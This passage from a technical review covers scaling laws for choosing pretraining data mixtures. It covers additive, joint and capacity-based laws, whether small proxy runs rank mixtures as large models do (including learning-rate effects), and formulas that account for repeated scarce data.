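| 700M parameters, joint | 0.24% | 0.38% | 0.26% | 0.40% |
| About 1B parameters, additive | 1.11% | 1.69% | 1.31% | 0.94% |
| About 1B parameters, joint | 0.39% | 1.46% | 1.05% | 0.71% |

The additive law's error was at least four times as high for a larger model, so most of the error comes from scale. Here the joint law predicts better than the additive law in every case, unlike in the seven-domain experiment.

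Both laws can be fitted with fewer mixtures than the main experiment used. The error stopped falling after about 10 mixtures for three or four domains and about 20 for six or eight, although the tests with six and eight domains used a single model size. With very few mixtures, the additive law was slightly more accurate because it has fewer constants. The fitting runs together took $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, about four times as many as the 7-billion-parameter test run, but a developer can reuse them for any validation set and any larger target.

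Shukor and colleagues also used the additive law to choose mixtures for new 7-billion-parameter models, one to minimise the average loss on the seven domains and another to minimise the loss on OpenHermes. Each model did best on the goal its mixture was chosen for, ahead of models trained on equal shares or SlimPajama's natural proportions. These runs lowered the learning rate gradually, as developers usually do, so the researchers could not compare their losses with the predictions. The best mixture seems less sensitive to the learning-rate schedule than the losses are. In the four-domain experiment, the best shares were 34%, 17%, 32% and 17% with a constant learning rate and 35%, 18%, 30% and 17% with a falling one.

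The mixtures used to fit the laws limit how far the laws can be trusted. They came from an evenly spaced grid with a minimum share for each domain, reported as 0.1. If that minimum applied to all seven domains, no domain could have had more than 40%, and the fit had no data on shares below 10%. The recommended mixture for OpenHermes had 4.8% books, and the law would have left out Wikipedia if the researchers had not set its share to 1%. The laws also assume fresh data from every domain, so they don't cover repeated data.

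### Dividing a model's capacity: CAMEL

The additive and joint laws are convenient formulas without a theory of why the mixture and the model size should interact. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (Li, Gu and Zhang, 2026) derives an interaction from limited capacity, in a law called CAMEL.

CAMEL assumes that every dataset is a blend of a few hidden domains, such as factual recall or reasoning. If $t_{ij}$ is the proportion of hidden domain $i$ in dataset $j$, a mixture $h$ gives that domain an effective share of $\eta_i = \sum_j t_{ij} h_j$. A model that devotes capacity $m_i$ to the domain has a loss of $C_i + A_i/m_i^{a_i}$ on it. Training then divides the total capacity $N$ so as to minimise the reducible part of the training loss:

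$$\min_m \sum_i \eta_i \frac{A_i}{m_i^{a_i}} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i m_i = N$$

At the minimum, moving a little capacity between domains brings no benefit, so $a_i A_i \eta_i / m_i^{a_i+1}$ must be equal for all of them. If all the exponents equal $a$, this gives

$$m_i = \frac{N}{Z}\,(A_i\eta_i)^{1/(a+1)}, \qquad Z = \sum_j (A_j\eta_j)^{1/(a+1)}$$

and substituting $m_i$ into the loss on domain $i$ turns its reducible part into

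$$A_i^{1/(a+1)}\, Z^a\, \eta_i^{-a/(a+1)}\, N^{-a}$$

The sum $Z$ depends on all the shares, which would make the formula hard to fit. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the exponents are nearly equal and that the effective shares vary little between mixtures, so they can treat $Z$ as constant. Adding up the domains with their weights in the validation data gives the law

$$L(N,h) = C + \sum_i \frac{K_i}{\eta_i^{\alpha_i} N^{\beta_i}}$$

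Treating $Z$ as constant is a rough approximation even for small changes, because $Z$ can change by about as much as the terms that remain in the law. For example, suppose two hidden domains have equal $A_i$ and $a = 1$, and the effective shares move from 80% and 20% to 70% and 30%. The reducible loss on the first domain rises by 10%, but the approximation with fixed $Z$ gives a rise of only 7%. Fitting $K_i$ and the exponents to real runs can compensate for some of this error.

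CAMEL's derivation assumes that the exponents $\beta_i$ are similar, but its best mixture changes with model size only because they differ. If they were all equal, $N$ would factor out of the sum and the best mixture would be the same for every model size. Domains with smaller exponents gain share as the model grows because their loss falls more slowly.

Li and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks but use only a few of them for each token. The models used for fitting ranged from 590 million parameters, with 12 million active per token, to 7 billion, with 150 million active. Li and colleagues first trained each model normally, then on a further 20 billion tokens with one of 11 mixtures. The mixtures were a reference and ten variants, each with the share of one of the five datasets raised or lowered by a fifth. The effective shares therefore varied little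 by design, but a search for the best mixture can go outside this narrow range.

CAMEL predicted the losses of a held-out model more accurately than the laws of Ye et al. and Shukor et al. did. The held-out model had 12 layers and the largest model used for fitting had 10, so this was a short extrapolation.

The longer test used a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active. The largest fitted model had one-eighth as many active parameters. The researchers compared benchmark scores, which they predict from validation losses with a separate formula, but did not compare predicted losses with measured ones. CAMEL's mixture had a weighted average score of 0.532. The mixtures from the other two scaling laws scored 0.526 and 0.519, one chosen on small models scored 0.514, and a human-designed one scored 0.496. Part of CAMEL's small lead may come from the researchers distributing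 its fitting runs differently from those of the competing methods.

### Where to spend the runs

Researchers usually train the same number of mixtures at every model size. Li and colleagues compared this with four other ways of dividing a budget: favouring small models, favouring large ones, starting from the middle sizes, and starting from the smallest and largest sizes. The last, which they call the hourglass, had the lowest prediction error at every budget they tried.

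The regression weights in the earlier example may explain the hourglass's advantage. The measurements at the two ends had weights of −0.8 and 1.3, so reducing their errors helps most. Small runs also take little computation, and large ones are closest to the target. Li and colleagues tested the hourglass on the same 12-layer model, and the advantage could be larger or smaller when extrapolating further. Without runs in the middle, a developer also couldn't detect that the assumed curve has the wrong shape.

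### Shared and specialised skills

Dai and Zheng's model of common and rare skills also assumes competition for capacity, but they calculate the division of capacity separately for each mixture. If the $k$-th most frequent skill in domain $i$ has a frequency proportional to $k^{-(b_i+1)}$, and a network learns the $x_i$ most frequent skills, the skills it has not learned make up a fraction $x_i^{-b_i}$ of the domain's skill occurrences.

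Learning the $H$ common skills once serves every domain, so a model with capacity $N$ has $N - H$ left for specialised skills:

$$\sum_i (x_i - H) \le N - H$$

The division of this remainder depends on the mixture. The noise term for limited data comes from their analysis of linear regression with data from several domains. With it, the loss on domain $i$ is approximately

$$L_i(N,D,h) = c_i\, x_i(N,h)^{-b_i} + A_i (D h_i)^{-a_i} + E_i$$

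The capacity term shifts the best mixture towards the validation mixture, and the noise term shifts it towards harder domains. Suppose the validation set has equal parts of two domains, $A_1$ is four times $A_2$, and both exponents $a_i$ are 1. The best share for the first domain is 67% under the noise term alone and 50% under the capacity term alone. A real model's best share is somewhere in between.

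The best mixture therefore depends more on the balance between $N$ and $D$ than on the overall scale. If a developer increases both so that the two terms shrink at the same rate, and the exponents are similar across domains, the best mixture hardly changes. The joint law of Shukor and colleagues behaves somewhat similarly. In their experiments with text and images, the best mixture under this law approached nearly the same limit at large scale whether one quantity grew in proportion to the other or only as its square root. The limit was different when one quantity stayed fixed or grew only logarithmically.

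Dai and Zheng tested their formula at two unseen scales. In the first test, they fitted it to models with 200 million parameters and 8 billion tokens, using 25 mixtures of four domains. They then used it to compute the best mixture for a model with 700 million parameters and 16 billion tokens, which takes seven times as much computation to train. A model trained on this mixture had a lower loss than models trained on the best mixture for the small scale or on the mixture computed from the additive law.

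The second test used seven domains and extrapolated from 122 million parameters and 10 billion tokens to 1 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens, about 25 times as much computation. The extrapolated mixture again did better than the best mixture for the small scale. This time it only tied with the additive law's mixture, but Shukor and colleagues had fitted that law to much larger runs, including some at the target scale.

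These results are impressive because each fit used only one combination of model size and amount of data. The formula's predictions about scale came entirely from its theoretical structure and from how losses differed between mixtures. This also calls for caution, because such a fit would not reveal an error in the structure. Both tests measured how good the chosen mixtures were, and choosing a good mixture is easier than predicting the loss accurately.

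### How far the best mixture moves

The evidence suggests that the best mixture changes somewhat with scale. In both of Dai and Zheng's tests, adjusting the mixture for scale lowered the loss. CAMEL predicts that larger models should get more textbooks and reference material and less mathematics and code. For models trained on text and images, the joint law predicts that the best mixture has more plain text as the model grows, and fewer documents that interleave text with images as the amount of data grows.

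The change in the best mixture with scale does not seem to matter much over the increases in scale tested so far. The additive law, under which the best mixture stays fixed, was nearly as accurate as the joint law on larger language models. When Shukor and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on text and images, mixtures from the two laws performed similarly well, and the researchers recommend the additive law as more practical. The tie in Dai and Zheng's second test also shows that a fixed mixture can do well if it comes from runs near the target scale.

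A flat minimum would explain how the best mixture can move with little effect on the loss. In the earlier two-domain example, a share five percentage points away from the best one raises the average loss by 0.0015, while a share 20 points away raises it by about 0.02. A developer can therefore ignore a small drift, but under AutoScale's rule a small drift at each step could add up over many steps to one too large to ignore.

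The formulas differ on whether the mixture still matters at much larger scales. In the additive and joint laws, part of the loss gap between two mixtures remains however large the model and dataset become. In CAMEL and in Dai and Zheng's formula, the gap disappears as models and data grow, provided that no domain is missing from either mixture. If two mixtures differ by 0.03 in loss, the additive law predicts the same difference for a model with 100 times as many parameters. If the gap instead shrinks in proportion to $N^{-0.35}$, it falls to about 0.006.

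The additive law's constant loss gap between mixtures leads to odd predictions at large scales. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the whole data term is only 0.037 at 10 trillion tokens. If the RedPajama experiment's gain of 0.026 held at that scale, the default mixture would need about 30 times as much data to reach the same loss, compared with 1.48 times at 100 billion tokens. A model's limited capacity could sustain part of the gap as data grows, but it is hard to see why the gap would persist if the model grew too. The constant gap is therefore more believable as an approximation near the fitted runs than as a prediction for the largest models.

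## Whether small runs rank mixtures as large runs do

Although the best mixture can shift with scale, as it did in the tests by Dai and Zheng, many developers use the mixture that did best in small runs. This works if the mixtures rank in the same order as the model grows. Several research groups have checked this by training small and large models on the same data. Their results seem to conflict, but the groups compared different mixtures and trained their models differently.

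### What rank invariance requires

Suppose a proxy has $N_p$ parameters and trains on $D_p$ tokens, while the target has $N_t$ parameters and trains on $D_t$ tokens. Rank invariance means that, for every pair of candidate mixtures $h$ and $h'$,

$$\operatorname{sign}\big[L(N_p,D_p,h)-L(N_p,D_p,h')\big]=\operatorname{sign}\big[L(N_t,D_t,h)-L(N_t,D_t,h')\big]$$

Whether small runs rank mixtures as large runs do depends on the candidate mixtures, the validation set and the two scales, so the rankings can match for some candidates and differ for others. A developer who only wants the best mixture just needs the same one to come first at both scales, because the order of the rest doesn't matter.

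The condition fails when two loss curves cross. As an invented example, let $n$ be the number of parameters in units of 100 million, and suppose the losses of two mixtures are

$$L_X = 2.10 + 0.80\,n^{-0.3}, \qquad L_Y = 2.00 + 0.95\,n^{-0.3}$$

| Parameters | 30M | 100M | 300M | 1B | 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with mixture X | 3.248 | 2.900 | 2.675 | 2.501 | 2.301 |
| Loss with mixture Y | 3.363 | 2.950 | 2.683 | 2.476 | 2.239 |
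| X minus Y | −0.115 | −0.050 | −0.008 | +0.025 | +0.062 |

Models do better with X up to about 390 million parameters, where the curves cross. Larger models do better with Y because its loss levels off at a lower value. Repeating the runs at 100 million parameters would give a more precise estimate of the 0.050 gap at that size, but would not show that the curves cross.

*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) makes the same point in general terms. The order of two options reverses if the gap between them changes, from the small model to the large one, by more than the better option's initial lead. Measuring the small runs more precisely does not show how much the gap will change. The paper also reports a reversal with data derived from Wikipedia. Repeating the data 36 times gave a lower loss than repeating it 24 times in models with 35 million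 parameters, but at 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139.

### Choosing between 25 corpora

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the largest open test of this kind, *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. A seed fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so runs that differ only in their seed show how much results vary by chance. Every model had a training budget of 100 tokens per parameter, but for sizes below 1 billion, runs with the second and third seeds stopped after a quarter of that budget.

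The corpora included well-known web collections, versions with stricter filters, versions without code or forum posts, and blends of two collections in different proportions. The test covers more kinds of decision than the choice of mixture shares. Magnusson and colleagues scored the models by their average accuracy on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of corpora, the winner was the one with the higher average accuracy over three full runs at 1 billion parameters. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the small models' scores give the same winner. Random guessing would get 50%.

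Models of 150 million parameters, each trained with roughly 2% of a target model's compute, ranked the corpora with a decision accuracy of about 80%. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so the models put about 60 pairs in the wrong order. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute spent on the small runs. It also depended on how the researchers scored the small models. Patel, Reddy and colleagues later found scores that rank the same corpora with far less compute, in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

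Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a curve to each corpus's results at several small sizes and extrapolating to the target scale. None gave more accurate decisions than ranking the corpora at a single size with the same compute. Extrapolation can in principle predict crossings, which a ranking at one size can't, but it also magnifies errors in the small runs, and in this test the benefit did not outweigh the added error.

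The measured curves crossed often. It is hard to establish which crossings were real, but the high accuracy of the simple ranking suggests that few were. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as two percentage points on most tasks for some corpora. With this much noise, two curves that run close together will appear to cross repeatedly.

### Proxies for targets with tuned settings

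Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate and batch size by a rule based on model size, so every corpus had the same settings at a given size. The learning rate controls how far the parameters move at each training step. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang and colleagues argue that companies usually work differently. A data team chooses the data with small runs, and a training team then tunes the settings for that data. The best dataset is then the one with the lowest loss after tuning:

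$$D^* = \arg\min_{D}\;\min_{\lambda}\; L_{\text{target}}(D,\lambda)$$

Small runs with the same training settings $\lambda$ can rank datasets wrongly because those settings happen to suit one dataset better than another. Wang and colleagues found such a case with models that all had 125 million parameters, trained on either a web corpus called DCLM or a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text. DCLM gave the lower loss at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher one.

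The main test used 23 datasets, called recipes. Ten came from The Pile. Four of these combined 70% web text with different proportions of scientific papers and forum questions, and the other six each left out one domain. Another six recipes combined higher-quality and lower-quality web pages in different proportions. The rest were three established web corpora and four versions of DCLM with stricter removal of repeated text.

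The proxies had 70 to 125 million parameters and belonged to three model families. The targets were GPT2-Large, with 774 million parameters, and Pythia-1B. For each target and recipe, Wang and colleagues searched all 72 combinations of six learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, which keeps parameter values small. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

The standard learning rates were $3\times10^{-4}$ for two families and $10^{-3}$ for the third. At these rates, the proxies' ranking had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking of the tuned GPT2-Large models. When the proxies' learning rate was below $10^{-4}$, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three families. Wang and colleagues recommend rates of $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$, one or two orders of magnitude below the usual choice.

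They also considered a team that tunes the target model on each of the proxy's top few recipes and keeps the best result. They measured regret, which is how much higher the resulting loss is than with the best recipe overall. When the proxy used a standard learning rate and the team tried only a few recipes, regret could exceed 0.25. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, that is about three times the drop in loss from doubling the training tokens of a 1-billion-parameter model from 20 billion to 40 billion. Regret was consistently smaller when the proxy used a small learning rate.

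The other settings mattered much less. With small learning rates, the correlation stayed above 0.90 across four batch sizes and four strengths of weight decay. It stayed above 0.85 when the proxies trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter, although that test used only 14 recipes and a target model of 410 million parameters. Small learning rates also reduced the differences between seeds.

### Why a small learning rate helps

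A single training step shows how the learning rate can change the order. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss, $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient of the validation loss, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. A step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g$. A Taylor expansion gives the change in validation loss:

$$\Delta L_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

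The first term measures alignment, the degree to which a step that reduces the training loss also reduces the validation loss. The second depends on how sharply the validation loss curves in the direction of the step. For example, suppose dataset A has an alignment of 1 and a curvature term $g^{\top}Hg$ of 8, while dataset B has an alignment of 0.8 and a curvature term of 2. At $\eta = 0.01$, A reduces the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0079. At $\eta = 0.1$, A reduces it by 0.06 and B by 0.07, so the order reverses.

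When the learning rate is small enough, the alignment determines how the recipes rank. Wang and colleagues found that the alignment is stable across model sizes. At small learning rates, each recipe's total alignment over the first 2,000 steps had a correlation above 0.98 between the small and large GPT-2 models. The proxy's alignment also had a correlation of about 0.88 with the tuned target's results, even at high learning rates where the correlation for the proxy's loss had fallen below 0.4.

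In the one-step analysis, the upper limit on the learning rate is proportional to the smallest difference in alignment between any two candidate datasets, so nearly equal candidates need a smaller learning rate than very different ones. There is also a lower limit, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds away changes below about $10^{-7}$ in a parameter of size 1.

The alignment term raises a concern about choosing mixture shares. If domain $i$ has gradient $g_i$, a mixture has the gradient $\sum_i h_i g_i$, and its alignment is

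$$g_{\text{val}}\cdot g = \sum_i h_i\,(g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_i)$$

This is linear in the shares, so a single domain always gives the highest value. Over many steps, the gradients change as the model learns, and a domain the model has already learned becomes less useful. A run with a very small learning rate captures less of this effect and may therefore undervalue balanced mixtures. The 23 recipes are a weak test of this, because ten of them vary the proportions of two sources and the others leave out a domain or process the data differently.

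Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about random-feature models. These are two-layer networks whose first layer has random weights that training leaves unchanged. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the functions that two training datasets teach, and let $L_{\text{val}}(f_A)$ and $L_{\text{val}}(f_B)$ be the validation losses of models that have learned them perfectly. If the two losses differ, the theorem states that

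$$\operatorname{sign}\big[L_{\text{val}}(A;\eta) - L_{\text{val}}(B;\eta)\big] = \operatorname{sign}\big[L_{\text{val}}(f_A) - L_{\text{val}}(f_B)\big]$$

for networks that are wide enough and train for enough steps $T$. The left side contains the expected losses after training with the learning rate $\eta$, which must lie between $c_0/T$ and a fixed maximum, where $c_0$ is a constant. The order of tuned models approaches the same limit as they become wider, which connects the small proxy to the large target.

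The theorem covers less than the experiments. The lower limit on $\eta$ ensures that training continues until the network has nearly learned its function, whereas a language model trained with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ is still far from that point when training ends. The theorem also assumes that each input has one correct output and that each training set covers all possible inputs. Under these assumptions, two mixtures of the same domains define the same function regardless of their shares, so their best possible losses are equal and the theorem does not apply. It therefore supports comparing datasets that define different functions, but not choosing the shares for a fixed set of domains.

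### How the results fit together

The Olmix study by Chen and colleagues trained proxies and 1-billion-parameter targets on the same mixtures of 24 web topics and scored each model by how well it predicted the correct answers to 52 tasks. The rank correlation between proxies and targets was 0.896 for proxies of 30 million parameters and 0.73 for proxies of 1 million. The 15-million-parameter proxies were nearly as reliable as the larger ones, so most of the improvement came between 1 and 15 million parameters.

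Some groups report rank correlations, and others report the share of correctly ordered pairs. If scores are roughly normally distributed, either figure can be converted into the other. The table gives converted figures in italics.

| Study | Candidates | Proxy and target | Target settings | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and Du | 64 random mixtures of 17 domains | "1M" and 1B | Fixed | 0.88–0.98 | 86–94% |
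| Chen and colleagues | Mixtures of 24 web topics | 30M and 1B | Fixed | 0.90 | *86%* |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 25 corpora | 150M and 1B | Fixed | *0.79* | 80% |
| Wang and colleagues, standard learning rate | 23 recipes | 70–125M and 774M | Tuned | below 0.75 | *below 78%* |
| Wang and colleagues, small learning rate | 23 recipes | 70–125M and 774M | Tuned | above 0.92 | *above 88%* |

On a common scale, the 80% accuracy reported in DataDecide is only slightly better than the correlation of 0.75 that Wang and colleagues present as unreliable. The two results look further apart than they are because they use different measures.

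Tuning explains part of the remaining difference. If a dataset does best at a low learning rate but all the models train at a higher one, the dataset is at a disadvantage at both sizes. The small and large rankings then agree, even though tuning would change the result. Wang and colleagues make this objection to DataDecide. DataDecide's figure still applies to a team that uses the same settings whatever data it chooses.

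The best training settings may also vary less among the Olmix candidates than among Wang and colleagues'. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, recipes with more high-quality web pages needed higher learning rates. Topics from one web corpus have all gone through the same filters, so mixtures of them may have more similar best learning rates. In that case, fixed settings would distort the rankings less in the Olmix experiments.

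A proxy ranks candidates less accurately when their target scores are closer together, even if nothing else changes. Suppose each proxy score equals the target score plus random noise, and the noise has half the standard deviation of the target scores. The correlation between proxy and target scores is then 0.89. If the target scores are half as spread out and the noise stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.71. The random mixtures that Mao and Du analysed are unusually easy to rank because they differ so widely. Developers who have already rejected the poor mixtures face a harder task than correlations measured on those mixtures suggest.

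Across ten tasks, Magnusson and colleagues found that comparing small models identified the better corpus more reliably when seeds changed the results little or the corpora's scores were far apart. If the standard deviation between runs is one percentage point, a comparison of two single runs picks the better corpus 98% of the time when the true gap is three points, but only 64% of the time when it is half a point. Such errors can lower the measured correlation between small and large runs even when the true order of the corpora is the same at every scale.

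### Evidence above 1 billion parameters

All the targets in the table have at most 1 billion parameters, and evidence at larger sizes is much thinner. *FLUX* (2026) compared three web corpora at 530 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The corpora ranked in the same order at every size by average score on nine benchmarks. However, three corpora give only three pairs, and the best two differed by only 1.1 percentage points at each of the two smaller sizes. Individual benchmarks were less consistent. On one set of easy science questions, the *FLUX* corpus was two points ahead of DCLM at 530 million parameters and 1.5 points behind at 1 billion.

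*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* covers a wider range of training budgets. The researchers trained 53 models on each dataset, the largest using about ten times the computation of a DataDecide target. They argue that tests at a single scale can't show whether an advantage will persist, grow or reverse. They also found that larger budgets favour looser filters, so the ranking of filters changes with budget.

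*ProMix* (2026) used a model of 15 million parameters to choose the shares of seven domains for training robots by imitation. The chosen mixture improved on equal shares by 7.3% to 11.4% at all three model sizes tested, including 7 billion parameters. A proxy's choice can therefore remain useful at a size more than 400 times larger. But equal shares may be easy to beat, so this result doesn't show that small and large models rank the candidate mixtures in the same order.

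In *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026) used models of 70 million parameters to plan the training of models with up to 12 billion. They wanted to bring several simple reasoning skills up to a required level with as few tokens as possible. In one comparison, they chose a fixed mixture with RegMix, which fits a regression to the results of many small runs. On the large model, this mixture took 40% fewer tokens than a mixture with equal shares, or 24% fewer after counting the search.

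As the search budget grew, the chosen mixture did better on the small model, but its performance on the large one went up and down. The extra search may have found mixtures suited to peculiarities of the small model. The evidence is limited because the comparison used three seeds and runs of only around 100,000 tokens.

Choi and colleagues found that the order in which a model receives the data also carries over from small models to large ones. Across six pairs of small and much larger models, following the small model's changing schedule saved 51% of the tokens on average. A fixed mixture with the same overall proportions kept most of that benefit, saving 42%.

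### Inexpensive checks

A team can estimate the noise by repeating a few proxy runs with different seeds. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 0.01 in loss. With two runs of each mixture, a gap of 0.02 between two mixtures' average losses is twice the standard error of the difference. A gap of 0.01 needs eight runs of each to reach the same ratio. Repeating runs makes most sense for the leading mixtures, since the order of the others won't affect the choice.

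The leading mixtures are also worth training at several learning rates, because the rate can change their order. In one test with 1-billion-parameter models, Wang and colleagues compared six proportions of higher-quality and lower-quality web pages. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-3}$, a 70:30 mixture seemed best. After the learning rate was tuned, that mixture was more than 0.05 worse than an equal mixture. Runs at rates below $10^{-3}$ ranked all six correctly. If the order changes with the learning rate, the team can tune the rate separately for each leading mixture or compare them all at a very small rate.

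Proxy runs at a very small learning rate can also stop early. With 70-million-parameter proxies, the ranking after 3,000 of 11,000 steps had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from the tuned targets. Rankings after 1,000 steps were less reliable because the learning rate was still rising from zero. These tests used each training example only once, so they do not cover mixtures that repeat a small domain many times.

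Neither check can detect a crossing at a larger size. To look for one, a team can train models on two or three of the leading mixtures at an intermediate scale. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, computation grows with the square of model size. A model one-fifth the size of the target then takes 4% of the target's computation, and three such models take 12%.

The change in the gap between two mixtures is as informative as their order. A lead that holds steady or grows between two sizes makes a reversal less likely. A shrinking lead is harder to interpret, because the gap may approach zero without changing sign, as it does in some scaling laws. In the invented example, X's lead shrinks from 0.050 at 100 million parameters to 0.008 at 300 million, which is a good reason to compare the two mixtures once more before training a model with 10 billion parameters. At that size, choosing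 X would raise the loss by 0.062.

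## Repetition, thresholds and other data combinations that break smooth predictions

Most of the estimators described so far ignore how much text each domain contains, in effect assuming that fresh data never runs out. Most also assume that loss changes smoothly with each domain's share of the mixture, so a few training runs can be used to predict the loss for mixtures between those tested. Both assumptions work reasonably well for large and varied web collections. They can fail for small corpora, for facts that a model either stores or doesn't, and for domains that are filtered differently or contain the same documents.

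### How often a model sees the same text

Suppose a corpus has $U$ unique tokens and makes up a share $h$ of a training run of $D$ tokens. The model then sees the corpus

$$r = \frac{hD}{U}$$

times. A corpus of 50 million tokens with a 10% share of a 10-billion-token run supplies 1 billion tokens, so the model sees it 20 times. A proxy that trains on 500 million tokens of the same mixture sees it only once. A formula fitted to such proxies describes the value of fresh text and has no information about the twentieth pass.

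*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) studied repetition in more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. Each run mixed scarce text with generic text that never repeated. The scarce text came from a single language (German, French or Swahili), a single domain (mathematics, science or Wikipedia), or the highest-scoring pages of a web crawl.

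When a corpus was repeated too often, the loss on held-out text of the same kind first fell and then rose, because the model was memorising its training examples. Sedova and colleagues report that the rise begins at a predictable number of repeats, whatever combination of mixture share, corpus size and training length produces that number. In one experiment with 26 million tokens of high-quality web pages, a 10% share (about 12 repeats) was still safe after a tenth of the training, but a 20% share (about 24 repeats) was not.

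In mixtures with generic text, the best number of repeats grew with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeats lose value after about four passes when the whole dataset repeats. Mixtures allow more repeats because the generic text keeps supplying new examples.

The best share from a small run can therefore be far too high for a larger one. With 50 million German tokens, the best share was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter model. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so both shares amount to roughly 20 repeats. Giving the larger model a 9.5% share would have meant about 100 repeats. However, the larger model was not tested above about 20 repeats, so its best share could be higher.

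### Two formulas that count repeats

Sedova and colleagues replace the number of training tokens with an effective amount of data, in which each further pass over the scarce corpus counts for less:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = (1-h)D + \tau U\Big[1 + \kappa\big(1 - e^{-(r-1)/\kappa}\big)\Big], \qquad L = E + \frac{A}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \gamma h$$

The constant $\tau$ is the value of a scarce token relative to a generic one, $\kappa$ sets how quickly repeats lose value, and $\gamma h$ is a penalty on the share. Twenty passes over 50 million tokens are worth 475 million fresh tokens if $\kappa$ is 10, and even unlimited passes are worth only 550 million. A longer version of the formula adds the number of parameters.

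The table compares this formula with a version that counts repeated tokens as fresh. The researchers fitted both to the first half of training and tested them on the second half, giving more weight to runs with many repeats. Wasted tokens are the part of a training run that the best mixture would not have needed to reach the same loss.

| Test | Counting repeats | Ignoring repeats |
|---|---|---|
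| $R^2$, German | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| $R^2$, mathematics | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| $R^2$, high-quality web pages | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| $R^2$, Wikipedia and scientific papers | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Wasted tokens (median) | 26% | 88% |

Extrapolating to a larger model was harder. On the largest model, which the researchers had left out of the fit, the recommended mixtures wasted 58% of the tokens for German and 24% for mathematics. Mixtures chosen without accounting for repetition wasted 100% and 97%, respectively.

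Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, count how much information a model takes from its data. They sort web documents into six bands by quality. If a run uses $M_d$ unique tokens from band $d$ and repeats them $r_d$ times on average, the information is

$$I = \sum_d f_d\, M_d \log D\,\Big(1 - e^{-\lambda(N)\, r_d/\log D}\Big)$$

where $f_d$ is the information density of the band. The rate $\lambda(N)$ increases with model size, so a larger model exhausts a text in fewer passes. The predicted loss is a power law in $I$.

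In the fitted formula, a token from one band carries about 40% as much information as a token from the band above. If $\lambda(N)/\log D$ is 0.1, then after nine passes over the best band, another pass adds about as much information per token as fresh text from the second-best band.

Liu and colleagues fitted InfoLaw to 27 runs, using nine models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters and three mixtures of the bands. They used it to predict the losses of new mixtures and larger models, up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, with a mean error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%. An ordinary power law in compute, fitted over the same range of sizes, predicted losses that were too low for the larger models.

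The low error is weaker evidence that InfoLaw can choose a good mixture. On 25 new mixtures at 1.2 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured losses was only 0.76. Still, the mixture that InfoLaw recommended for a 2.5-billion-parameter model gave a lower loss than the preset mixtures. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 500 billion tokens of source text, the recommended share of the best 5% of documents falls from 55% to 40% as training grows from 300 billion to 1 trillion tokens. The number of times these documents are repeated still rises from about 7 to 16, which is close to the range that Sedova and colleagues found.

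Both formulas describe diminishing returns only. At a fixed share, effective data and information keep growing with training, so the predicted loss keeps falling. Neither formula can reproduce the rise that Sedova and colleagues observed within their own runs. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* adds a term for it:

$$L = A_N + \frac{B}{\sqrt{r}} + P N r$$

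The last term grows with both repetition and model size. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best $r$ proportional to $N^{-2/3}$, so doubling the model size lowers the best number of repeats by 37%. When the formula was fitted to models of up to 80 million parameters, the repeat counts it predicted for two corpora at 200 million parameters gave losses within 0.04 of the lowest measured. On a third corpus, it predicted that 4 repeats would be best at 520 million parameters, but 8 gave a lower loss.

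### Making small runs repeat as much as large ones

A developer can also keep an existing estimator and change the small runs. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) shrank every corpus by the same factor as the training run. For a full run of 3.74 billion tokens, they mixed web text with WikiText, which has 117 million tokens from good Wikipedia articles. For a run one-sixteenth as long, they kept one-sixteenth of WikiText, so a given share of WikiText in the mixture produced the same number of repeats as in the full run.

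The table shows how many percentage points separated the best share in a single set of these short runs from the best share in the full run. The short and full runs used models of the same size.

| Parameters | 30M | 124M | 345M | 757M | 1.17B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus in the short runs | 25 | 65 | 75 | 75 | 85 |
| Corpus shrunk to match repeats | 55 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

At 1.17 billion parameters, the best WikiText share in the full run was 15%. The short runs with the full corpus did best when trained on WikiText alone, since even a 100% share meant only two repeats. Shrinking the corpus to match the full run's repetition failed for the smallest model. Its best mixture repeated WikiText about 24 times, so the shrunken corpus had too few different tokens to learn from.

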